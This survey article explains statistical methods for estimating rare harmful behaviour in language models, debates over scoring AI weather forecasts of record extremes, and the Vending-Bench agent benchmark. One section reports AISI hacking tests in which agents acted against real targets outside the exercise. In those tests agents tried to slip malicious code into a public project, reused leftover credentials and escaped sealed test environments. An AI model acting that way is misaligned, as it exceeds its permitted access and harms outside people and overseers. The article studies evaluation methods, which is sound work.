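The last sum is an average over answers from the unsafe version, with each harmful answer weighted by T(x)/U(x). Suppose the only harmful answer is one that the target gives once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives half the time. Its weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of 100 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, which matches the target's true rate. Sampling the target itself 100 times would produce no harmful answer 99% of the time.

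The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the target can, but it can still be wrong in nearly every test. Suppose the target has two harmful answers, a common one with a probability of 99 in a million and a rare one with a probability of 1 in a million. If the unsafe version gives the rare one half the time and the common one almost never, nearly every estimate will be about 1 in a million, which is 100 times too low. The average over enough tests is still right because, very rarely, the common answer appears and gets an enormous weight. Repeating the test a few times would not expose the problem, since the repeats would give similar estimates.

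Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by shifting the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They then bring this version closer to the target by blending the two models and letting the target write the later part of each answer. They choose the settings that should make the estimates vary least.

Estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples, 10 to 20 times as many. This was enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The reduction in samples was larger for rarer behaviour, such as flattering agreement with the user in reply to harmless questions.

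Direct sampling is a weak check on estimates for the rarest answers. With 10,000 samples, the smallest nonzero estimate is one in 10,000, and an estimate of one in 1,000 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The paper also reports probabilities as low as 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling could not confirm. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't apply it to a commercial model without the developer's help.

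Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries. They split 7,725 paraphrases at random, and their predictions from 30% of them matched the results for the other 70% well. But a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both sets, and the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the one used for prediction. This made the task much easier than predicting the worst case for a new kind of request in a large deployment.

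### Events as rare as one in a billion

Estimators for much rarer events are hard to check, because measuring a probability of one in a billion to within about 10% takes roughly 100 billion ordinary runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by choosing events whose true probability they can compute in another way. Their main event is the appearance of a given token anywhere in the output. For each of many ordinary runs, they add up the probabilities that the model gives this token at each step until it first appears, then average these sums across runs. This gives a precise answer even if the token never appears in any of the runs.

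Their September paper also uses importance sampling, but it changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, instead of its activations. Further training makes the event more likely, with a penalty that grows as the model departs from the original. If the penalty is too small, the altered model produces the event in only a few of the possible ways, as in the example with two harmful answers, and if it is too large, the event stays rare. The procedure adjusts the penalty during training according to how unequal the samples' importance weights are.

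Yang and colleagues tried this on more than 300 events and two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training. After training, it used only 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average.

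Unlike the April method, this one needs no examples of the event, which are hard to get when the event is very rare. But it does need a signal to steer training towards the event. For a token, the signal is the token's own probability. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as the delete command. Preliminary tests indicate that a broader signal like this can work, but the errors grow as it matches the event less closely. Nobody has yet verified an estimate for a realistic harm at these probabilities.

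The estimator published in July addresses a different source of randomness, the input. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often a random input makes a model at temperature zero pick a particular token. Their method, multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a chain of common ones. If a tenth of the samples reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, nine levels lead to an event with a probability of one in a billion. At each level, the program discards the samples that fall short, copies the others and randomly alters the copies to create new samples.

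The program moves points in the space of the model's activations, since text can't be changed in small, continuous steps. Some of the points it finds may not correspond to any possible text. The method needs a moderate amount of compute, because it avoids the compute-heavy gradient passes through the whole model that importance sampling over inputs requires. But it must work through the levels one after another, which makes it slower than its main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). QLD splits stored activations into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent.

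Parulekar and Liu tested only transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times in that sample, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%.

### How to score an estimate

The ranking of these estimators depends on how the researchers score errors. Suppose the true probability is one in a million, and three estimators return one in 10 million, one in 100,000 and zero.

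| Scoring rule | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, relative to the truth | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Squared error of the base-10 logarithm | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 | infinite |

Under squared error, an estimate of zero scores almost as well as one that is ten times too low, and far better than one that is ten times too high. An estimator that always returned zero would therefore score well. The logarithmic rule penalizes the two tenfold errors equally. The Itakura–Saito loss, used in earlier work on this problem, penalizes the underestimate almost five times as heavily as the overestimate.

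According to Parulekar and Liu, importance sampling over inputs often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that triggers them. Earlier researchers avoided the infinite losses that zeros can cause by adjusting every estimator's results before scoring, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real evaluation. Parulekar and Liu instead propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and have a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

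When overestimates and underestimates were penalised roughly equally, their own method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. They conclude that the choice should depend on the use, and that the method that overestimates is better suited to a cautious safety audit. An auditor could also multiply the less biased estimate by a stated safety factor, which would keep the estimate separate from the margin added for caution.

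Yang and colleagues object to average squared error for another reason. An importance-sampling estimator can be far too low in almost every run and enormously too high in a very rare one. A practical number of repeats will usually miss the rare run, so the measured average error looks acceptable. In the example with two harmful answers, the usual estimate of one in a million is 100 times too low, yet its relative squared error is only 0.98. They therefore report the largest error, in orders of magnitude, among the best 95% of repeated runs. That figure is 2 for the same estimator, which makes the failure obvious, but it ignores the worst 5% of runs.

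### Finding a failure is not counting failures

Many safety tests don't estimate probabilities. In red teaming, people or programs search for an input that makes the model misbehave. One success proves that the failure is possible, which random sampling might never do. But as Yang and colleagues note, it doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

Jones and colleagues note that a search for harmful answers can overstate or understate a model's risk. It can find inputs so contrived that no user would ever send them, or miss common failures because it covered the wrong inputs or stopped too early. If two models each yield one harmful answer after a week of searching, one might still fail 1,000 times as often as the other in ordinary use.

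The right approach depends on who causes the failure. If ordinary users get harmful answers by chance, the number of such answers depends on their probability, and a developer can consider that number alongside the harm each one does. If an attacker is also searching for harmful answers, a low average probability is little reassurance, because the attacker will keep using any input that works and may publish it. The worst input a competent search can find is then a better measure of the risk.

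Estimates can also help direct a search. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

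### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed failures in one of its tests. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the exercise. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

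Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% range of 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI counted 19 separate actions, but several came from the same run, so the calculation should count runs.

Even so, the range is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that runs are independent. According to Business Standard, agents in later runs found and reused account credentials that an earlier agent had left behind. A failure in one run could therefore make another more likely, and ten connected failures provide less information than ten independent ones.

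The overall rate also doesn't describe any single model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If all seven models had equal shares of the runs, about 17 each, these two would have failed in 10 of roughly 35 runs, or 29%. The other five had no failures, but 17 clean runs would still leave an upper bound of 16% on each model's failure rate, so the test can't show that those models are safe.

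The 8.2% figure also doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. To measure what the models could do, AISI gave the agents live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) also reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model got out of a supposedly sealed test and into a real organization's systems. If the incidents were independent, the 95% range for their rate is about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000 runs.

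AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's. The counts aren't directly comparable, because AISI included failed attempts and Anthropic's incidents were successful break-ins. Most of Anthropic's agents also presumably couldn't reach the internet, whereas AISI's had access from the start. Because of this change in conditions, a forecast based on Anthropic's runs would have been badly wrong for AISI's, however well it fitted the tail.

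AISI has since recreated the situation in simulation, where it can repeat the test without endangering anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. The behaviour is not rare once an agent is in such a situation. Its overall rate is the probability that an agent enters the situation multiplied by the probability that it then behaves this way. Simulation can measure the second probability, provided the model behaves the same way there as in real use, but the first depends on the access users give their agents.

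## AI weather models and record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A forecast based on past cases can go badly wrong when conditions differ from those cases, as they do when the weather breaks a record. Physics-based weather models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture will move. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state follows another. They now match or beat physics-based models on average error while using far less computing power, and some weather centres use them. In 2026, researchers came to opposite conclusions about whether AI models can also forecast record-breaking weather. Much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the forecasts.

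The main physics-based model in the dispute is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Competing AI models include GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, FuXi from Fudan University in Shanghai and Aurora from Microsoft. All five are deterministic, meaning they give a single number for the temperature at a given place and time, without a probability.

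### Why AI models forecast so few records

Small errors in today's measurements grow quickly, so the same starting point can lead to several kinds of weather a week later. Suppose that, given everything forecasters know today, a city has a 70% chance of reaching 36 °C next Friday and a 30% chance of reaching 42 °C. Its record is 40 °C. If Y is the temperature that occurs and x is the forecast, the expected squared error is

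E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − E[Y])²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when x equals the mean, which here is 0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 42 = 37.8 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore forecast 37.8 °C. It never forecasts a record, although one occurs on three in ten such Fridays. Statisticians call this forecast the conditional mean, because it averages the outcomes that are still possible given today's information. Some developers train their models to minimise absolute error instead, so those models forecast the median, which here is 36 °C.

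HRES calculates one possible course of the weather. If its run were a random draw from the possible outcomes, it would forecast 42 °C on three Fridays in ten, which is the right frequency, but often on the wrong Fridays. Its expected squared error would be 15.1, twice the mean forecast's 7.6, so its RMSE would be √2 times as large.

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* that models with better single forecasts at long lead times get them by reducing the variance of their forecasts, which makes them underestimate the chance of unlikely events. GraphCast's single forecasts scored better than Pangu-Weather's, but this lead almost vanished when the researchers grouped forecasts from nine different starting times into sets of possible outcomes and scored the sets.

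The effect grows with lead time, because the range of possible outcomes widens. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) counted the wind records that several models forecast over land in 2020. FuXi forecast 1,096 records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES forecast 4,438 and 4,681 at the same lead times. The actual number was 2,676 or 5,096, depending on the estimate of past weather used.

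### HRES does better on records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. It identifies records using ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which is also the AI models' main training data. A heat record is any temperature above the highest ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017, so a mild day in January could count. The paper defines cold and wind records the same way.

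In 2020, the grid's 244,450 land cells had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break the record in many neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller. Heat records made up about one in 1,100 of the temperatures in the test, so even large errors on them would barely change a model's overall mean squared error.

Across all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models did better than HRES on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

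The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the actual records would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's errors grew much less, and hardly at all for cold records. Zhang and colleagues think the AI models have a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in their training data. In their view, these models interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas the equations in HRES apply just as well to record-breaking weather.

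### The forecaster's dilemma

To measure errors on records, Zhang and colleagues selected the cases in which a record occurred and ignored the others. The square of their measure is the outcome-weighted MSE:

outcome-weighted MSE = sum of squared errors where a record occurred / number of records

Someone who forecasts 42 °C for the example city every Friday gets a perfect score of zero, because the score leaves out the Fridays that reach only 36 °C. In general, the best forecast under this score is the average of all outcomes above the record, however unlikely a record is. Forecasters who report what they actually expect can therefore score worse than someone who always predicts extremes, a problem that Sebastian Lerch and three colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

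Selecting by outcome also makes a perfect mean forecast appear to underpredict, because the mean averages high and low outcomes and the selection discards the low ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that the resulting error is always towards underprediction and that, for any given forecast, it never shrinks as the threshold rises. Suppose the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Days above 40, 42 and 44 °C then average 41.1, 42.7 and 44.6 °C, so the correct mean forecast of 38 °C is too low by 3.1, 4.7 and 6.6 degrees. These errors grow almost linearly, like the ones Zhang and colleagues found, although this forecast has no ceiling.

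Zhang and colleagues discuss the dilemma and report several checks against it. One check measured precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. Shifting all of a model's forecasts upwards usually raises recall and lowers precision. HRES had better precision than each AI model at the same recall, so it was not simply forecasting more records. Another check used only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES again had smaller errors.

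### A false alarm costs three times as much as a miss

The threshold-weighted MSE, which Robert Taggart proposed in 2022, includes false alarms. For a heat record t, a forecast x and an observed temperature y, the penalties are:

| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Hit (x and y both above t) | (x − y)² |
| Miss (only y above t) | (y − t)² |
| False alarm (only x above t) | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
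| Neither above t | 0 |

The score is the average penalty over all cases. Suppose the forecast x and the observation y lie on opposite sides of the record t, each at a distance a from it. In a miss, y − t = a, so the penalty is a². In a false alarm, x − t and t − y both equal a, so the penalty is a² + 2a² = 3a². With a record of 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C gives a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C gives a penalty of 12. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases.

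The asymmetry comes from the squared error, which adds a penalty for each degree between the forecast and the observation, with larger penalties for degrees farther from the observation. The threshold-weighted version keeps only the penalties for degrees above the record. In a miss, the forecast is below the record and the observation is above it, so the remaining degrees are the ones closest to the observation, which have the smallest penalties. In a false alarm, the observation is below the record and the forecast is above it, so the remaining degrees are the ones farthest from the observation, which have the largest penalties.

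Here are the expected scores of three forecasters in the Friday example:

| Forecaster | MSE | Outcome-weighted MSE | Threshold-weighted MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (always 37.8 °C) | 7.6 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Random run (42 °C with 30% probability, otherwise 36 °C) | 15.1 | 25.2 | 5.0 |
| Alarmist (always 42 °C) | 25.2 | 0 | 14.0 |

The alarmist gets the better outcome-weighted score, but a forecaster who misses every record gets the better threshold-weighted score. The second result arises because Taggart designed the threshold-weighted score so that the conditional mean always does best, or ties for best when it lies below the record. The score therefore suits AI models trained on squared error. It also gives no credit for a near miss, so on a day that reaches 42 °C, forecasts of 39.9 °C and 30 °C both receive a penalty of 4.

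### Three rankings from the same forecasts

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied both weighted scores to the same forecasts. Zhang also led the study that favoured HRES. The researchers compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora over land in 2022, at lead times of one to ten days. All four models started from ECMWF's operational analysis, its routine estimate of the current weather, which the researchers also used to check the forecasts.

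They also used a third score, the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, introduced in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper by Biegert and three colleagues. This score recalibrates every model before scoring it. For each place and lead time, a statistical procedure uses what happened after each level of forecast to replace the single number with a range of outcomes and their probabilities. The procedure assumes only that a higher forecast never means lower temperatures. The score then compares these probabilities with the outcome at every temperature above the record.

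This score doesn't penalize a model that is always two degrees too cold, because recalibration removes the error. It measures how well the model's forecasts separate days that break records from days that don't. The score reflects "potential" performance because recalibration uses the same outcomes that the forecasts are then scored against. Users who recalibrate tomorrow's forecast have only past outcomes, so their results will probably be somewhat worse.

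The three scores gave three rankings:

- **Outcome-weighted MSE.** HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind, and Pangu-Weather was generally worst.
- **Threshold-weighted MSE.** Aurora was generally best, and at longer lead times HRES was considerably worse than all three AI models.
- **Recalibrated score.** No model won throughout. Aurora was best on heat records ten days ahead, Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold records at medium and long lead times, and differences on wind records shrank with lead time.

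Aurora missed more heat records than HRES (73% compared with 47%), but a smaller share of its heat alarms were false (29% compared with 65%). The next table gives these published rates as counts per 100 records that occurred.

| Model | Heat: misses / false alarms | Cold: misses / false alarms | Wind: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 / 99 | 49 / 43 | 62 / 62 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 / 18 | 94 / 4 | 96 / 14 |
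| GraphCast | 70 / 30 | 70 / 18 | 91 / 19 |
| Aurora | 73 / 11 | 65 / 10 | 90 / 6 |

*Calculated from the results of Biegert and colleagues, all lead times together.*

False alarms account for 65% to 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted MSE, depending on the type of record. The outcome-weighted score doesn't count them, so HRES moves from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when the evaluator uses that score instead.

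Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted MSE into three parts:

score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so it is the same for every model. Discrimination measures how much information the forecasts contain about the outcome, and miscalibration is the part of the score that recalibration would remove. In the Friday example, the random run contains no information about which Fridays will be hot, so the average outcome is 37.8 °C whether it forecasts 36 °C or 42 °C. Recalibration replaces both forecasts with 37.8 °C and lowers the score from 5.0 to 1.2, so the whole difference between the random run's score and the mean forecast's score is miscalibration.

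The results for the real models were similar. Discrimination was about the same for all four, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind, but HRES's miscalibration rose sharply with lead time. "Calibrated" here means that a forecast equals the average of the outcomes that follow it, and ECMWF doesn't design a single physics run to meet that standard. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the physics in HRES, but it suggests that a user with a good archive of past forecasts could remove much of the difference between the models.

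### Forecasting probabilities instead of one number

Weather services usually avoid the choice between a mean and a single run by using an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or model settings. If 15 of 50 forecasts break the record, the forecast probability of a record is 30%. Developers train AI ensembles to reproduce the whole range of outcomes, so the training doesn't favor smoothing extremes away. Zhang and colleagues still expected these ensembles to forecast records poorly, because they are trained on the same past weather.

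A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is an example. The Princeton tests subtract it from 1, but weather researchers don't, so lower is better here. If a record has a 30% chance, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0% and 0.70 for a forecast of 100%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to quantities by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Its threshold-weighted version adds up only the scores for thresholds above the record. Because the evaluator sets the record in advance and scores every day, forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating the chance of a record.

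Two studies from October 2026 used such scores to compare AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Weather services routinely correct their ensembles statistically, so the study also tested a corrected version of the physics ensemble, which scored 14% better than the raw one.

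About 48% more heat records occurred than the raw physics ensemble's probabilities implied, while the number was within about 3% of WeatherNext 2's forecast. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. When London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 members of the physics ensemble, even in the forecast from 12 hours before.

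The share of records that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast is subject to the forecaster's dilemma, because it ignores days without a record and so doesn't penalize false alarms. The corrected physics ensemble did as well as WeatherNext 2 on this measure, at 9% to 16%, partly because it forecast too many records. The AI models' better Brier scores are stronger evidence, since Brier scores also count false alarms.

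Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using a coarser grid and ERA5 as the reference. One of the ensembles, GenCast-mini, is a deliberately small model.

| Record | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% better | 2% to 10% better |
| Cold | 34% to 41% better | 9% to 17% better |
| Wind, three larger models | 16% to 19% better | still better, by less for more extreme records |
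| Wind, GenCast-mini | 29% worse | worse |

*Threshold-weighted CRPS of the AI ensembles relative to the physics ensemble, from Van Velthoven and colleagues.*

They then raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps based on the year-to-year standard deviation of each place's monthly extremes. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI models' advantage in forecasting heat two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%. At the same level for wind, WeatherNext 2 and another model, U-Cast, fell behind the physics ensemble ten days ahead. Only 28 heat cases were that extreme, and neighbouring cells may share the same heatwave, so the heat figure is weak evidence of how the models handle such events.

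A model's score on record-breaking weather can improve almost entirely because of days without a record. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from such cases, where it gave a record less probability than the physics ensemble did. In the cases with a record, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but readers of "better at forecasting records" will probably expect more warning of the records that occur. For cold, by contrast, WeatherNext 2's average error in the threshold-weighted score was about half that of the physics ensemble on the 203 cases at least two standard deviations beyond the record.

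### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so evaluators compare forecasts with an estimate. Two such estimates, ERA5 and the operational analysis, combine observations with different versions of ECMWF's physics model, and they often differ on which temperatures are records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

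This disagreement can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated Zhang's comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. They kept the forecasts and the selected records the same and changed only the data they used to measure the errors.

| Forecast, two days ahead | RMSE against ERA5 | RMSE against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat records: HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| Heat records: GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
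| Wind records: HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind records: GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

On heat records, HRES and the AI models each do better than the other when the reference is the data they start from. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored each model against its own reference, the operational analysis for HRES and ERA5 for the AI models. They also compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from the operational analysis, and scored them all against that analysis. HRES still did better, but the analysis comes from the same family of models as HRES. On wind records, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES had the smaller error whichever reference data they used.

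The choice of reference data also affects results for AI ensembles. When scored against ERA5, the models that Wessel and colleagues tested lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used the operational analysis as the reference, the three ensembles that start from ERA5 mostly did worse than the physics ensemble near the heat record.

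Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, defining records from each station's own history. This comparison doesn't rely directly on either set of estimates, although both use station measurements as input. At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 7% better. At 84 hours, they were 19% and 16% better. About half of all station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. The AI models therefore kept their lead on heat, but at 72 hours it was less than half as large as when the forecasts were compared with the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues did not compare forecasts with station measurements, so their results for cold and wind still depend on the choice of analysis.

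### What the two sides still dispute

The case for physics-based models is strongest for wind. The physics-based model HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed record-breaking winds regardless of which reference data was used, and the AI ensembles' advantage was less consistent for wind than for temperature.

The forecaster's dilemma also explains less of HRES's success than its critics suggest. Wessel and colleagues say that HRES does well on observed records because a single run doesn't shrink towards the mean. But on record days, a random draw from the correct range of outcomes would be too low by the same average amount as the mean forecast, and its squared error would be larger (25.2 compared with 17.6 in the Friday example). A random draw would also be above the mean only about half the time, whereas HRES was above the physics ensemble's mean in more than 80% of the record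 cases. HRES's finer grid may give it extra information, or HRES may resemble the reference data. It may also exaggerate heat, since it forecast 152 heat records for every 100 that occurred in 2022, but that wouldn't explain its results for cold or wind, where it forecast 95 and 99 records per 100. The remaining possibility, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, is that deterministic AI models fall short even of the correct mean when the weather is unprecedented.

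The best evidence that learning from past weather doesn't impose a firm ceiling at the old record comes from AI ensemble forecasts of heat. Such a ceiling would have made the models give too little probability to new heat records, but WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen gave them roughly the right probability and kept their advantage at weather stations. The growing errors that suggested a ceiling would also appear in a perfect mean forecast. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the check on cases in which both models forecast a record, this time for heat, the result depended on the reference data. The AI models did better than HRES when scored against ERA5, but worse when scored against the operational analysis.

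These results don't settle whether AI models can extrapolate, because a record in London may resemble ordinary summer weather in Madrid, which appears many times in a global model's training data. Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the models and checking whether they can still forecast such events. They also note that their study covers one variable in one year, and that ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now also testing probabilistic AI models.

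In a May press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Zhang's co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. The October results weaken that claim for heat forecasts, but most AI models still get their starting state from a physics-based system. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model in parallel, which also makes sense if the critics are right.

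### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A city that opens cooling centres for a heatwave that never comes wastes some money, but if it keeps them closed during a record heatwave, people may die. None of the three scores that Biegert and colleagues compared suits this city. The outcome-weighted MSE does not penalise false alarms, the threshold-weighted MSE penalises them more than misses of the same size, and the recalibrated score measures information but does not show when to act.

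The city should choose the forecast with the lowest average cost over all days, using its own estimates of the damage. Let a miss cost L and a false alarm cost C. If p is the probability of a record, staying closed has an expected cost of p × L and opening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Opening is cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the city should act whenever the probability exceeds 10%. An evaluator can apply this rule to each ensemble's past forecasts, count the misses and false alarms, and add up their costs. The total is a proper score for this city's decision.

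The ordinary Brier score is less suitable because it in effect averages performance over all probability thresholds from 0% to 100%. Half of its weight goes to thresholds above 50%, which suit users for whom a false alarm is worse than a miss. An ensemble with the better Brier score could still perform worse at a 10% threshold.

If the city has only deterministic forecasts and acts whenever one exceeds the record, the better model depends on how much a miss costs relative to a false alarm. In 2022, HRES had about 26 fewer misses than Aurora per 100 heat records but 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the break-even ratio is about 2. But the city could act on Aurora's forecasts at a lower temperature, for example whenever they come within a degree of the record. That would turn some misses into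 hits but add false alarms. Since the two models' forecasts contain about the same amount of information, much of HRES's advantage for such a city could disappear.

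## Vending-Bench: keeping a simulated business running

An agent that runs a business has to deal with the results of its own decisions, which often appear days later. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built a benchmark to test how well agents do this. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models operate a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time. Each step is easy, and the benchmark measures whether agents can keep taking easy steps without losing track of what they are doing.

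### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It can search the web, send and read emails, check its storage and bank balance, and write notes. A second agent, which takes instructions in plain text, fills the machine, sets prices and collects cash. Each action takes between 5 minutes and 5 hours of simulated time. The agent can also end the day. Every morning it receives a list of sales and any new email.

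To get stock, the agent finds a wholesaler online and emails an order. GPT-4o writes the wholesaler's replies. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they are in storage. The second agent can put them in the machine only after that. Sales depend on price, weekday, season, weather and the variety of products.

The score is the agent's net worth at the end of the run, counting cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock at its purchase price. Each model had five runs of 5 to 10 hours. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. By comparison, a τ-bench task takes about 10 turns, according to an Andon Labs slide shown by AI Engineer (2026).

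### Why easy steps can add up to failure

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that stops its sales. If it never recovers from such a mistake, it has a 2.6% chance (0.99^365) of still selling after a year. If it takes two days on average to notice and fix the mistake, it loses only about 2% of its selling days. The ability to recover therefore matters more over a long run than a small difference in the error rate.

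Delivery delays make recovery harder. An agent that finds its machine empty on Thursday has to work out whether it failed to order on Monday or the delivery is still on its way. If it orders again while the first delivery is still coming, it ties up its cash in a second one.

### Good averages, failed runs

| | Mean | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
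| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 16% |

*Final net worth in the original tests, from Backlund and Petersson. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and minimum are identical, so its row probably rests on a single run.*

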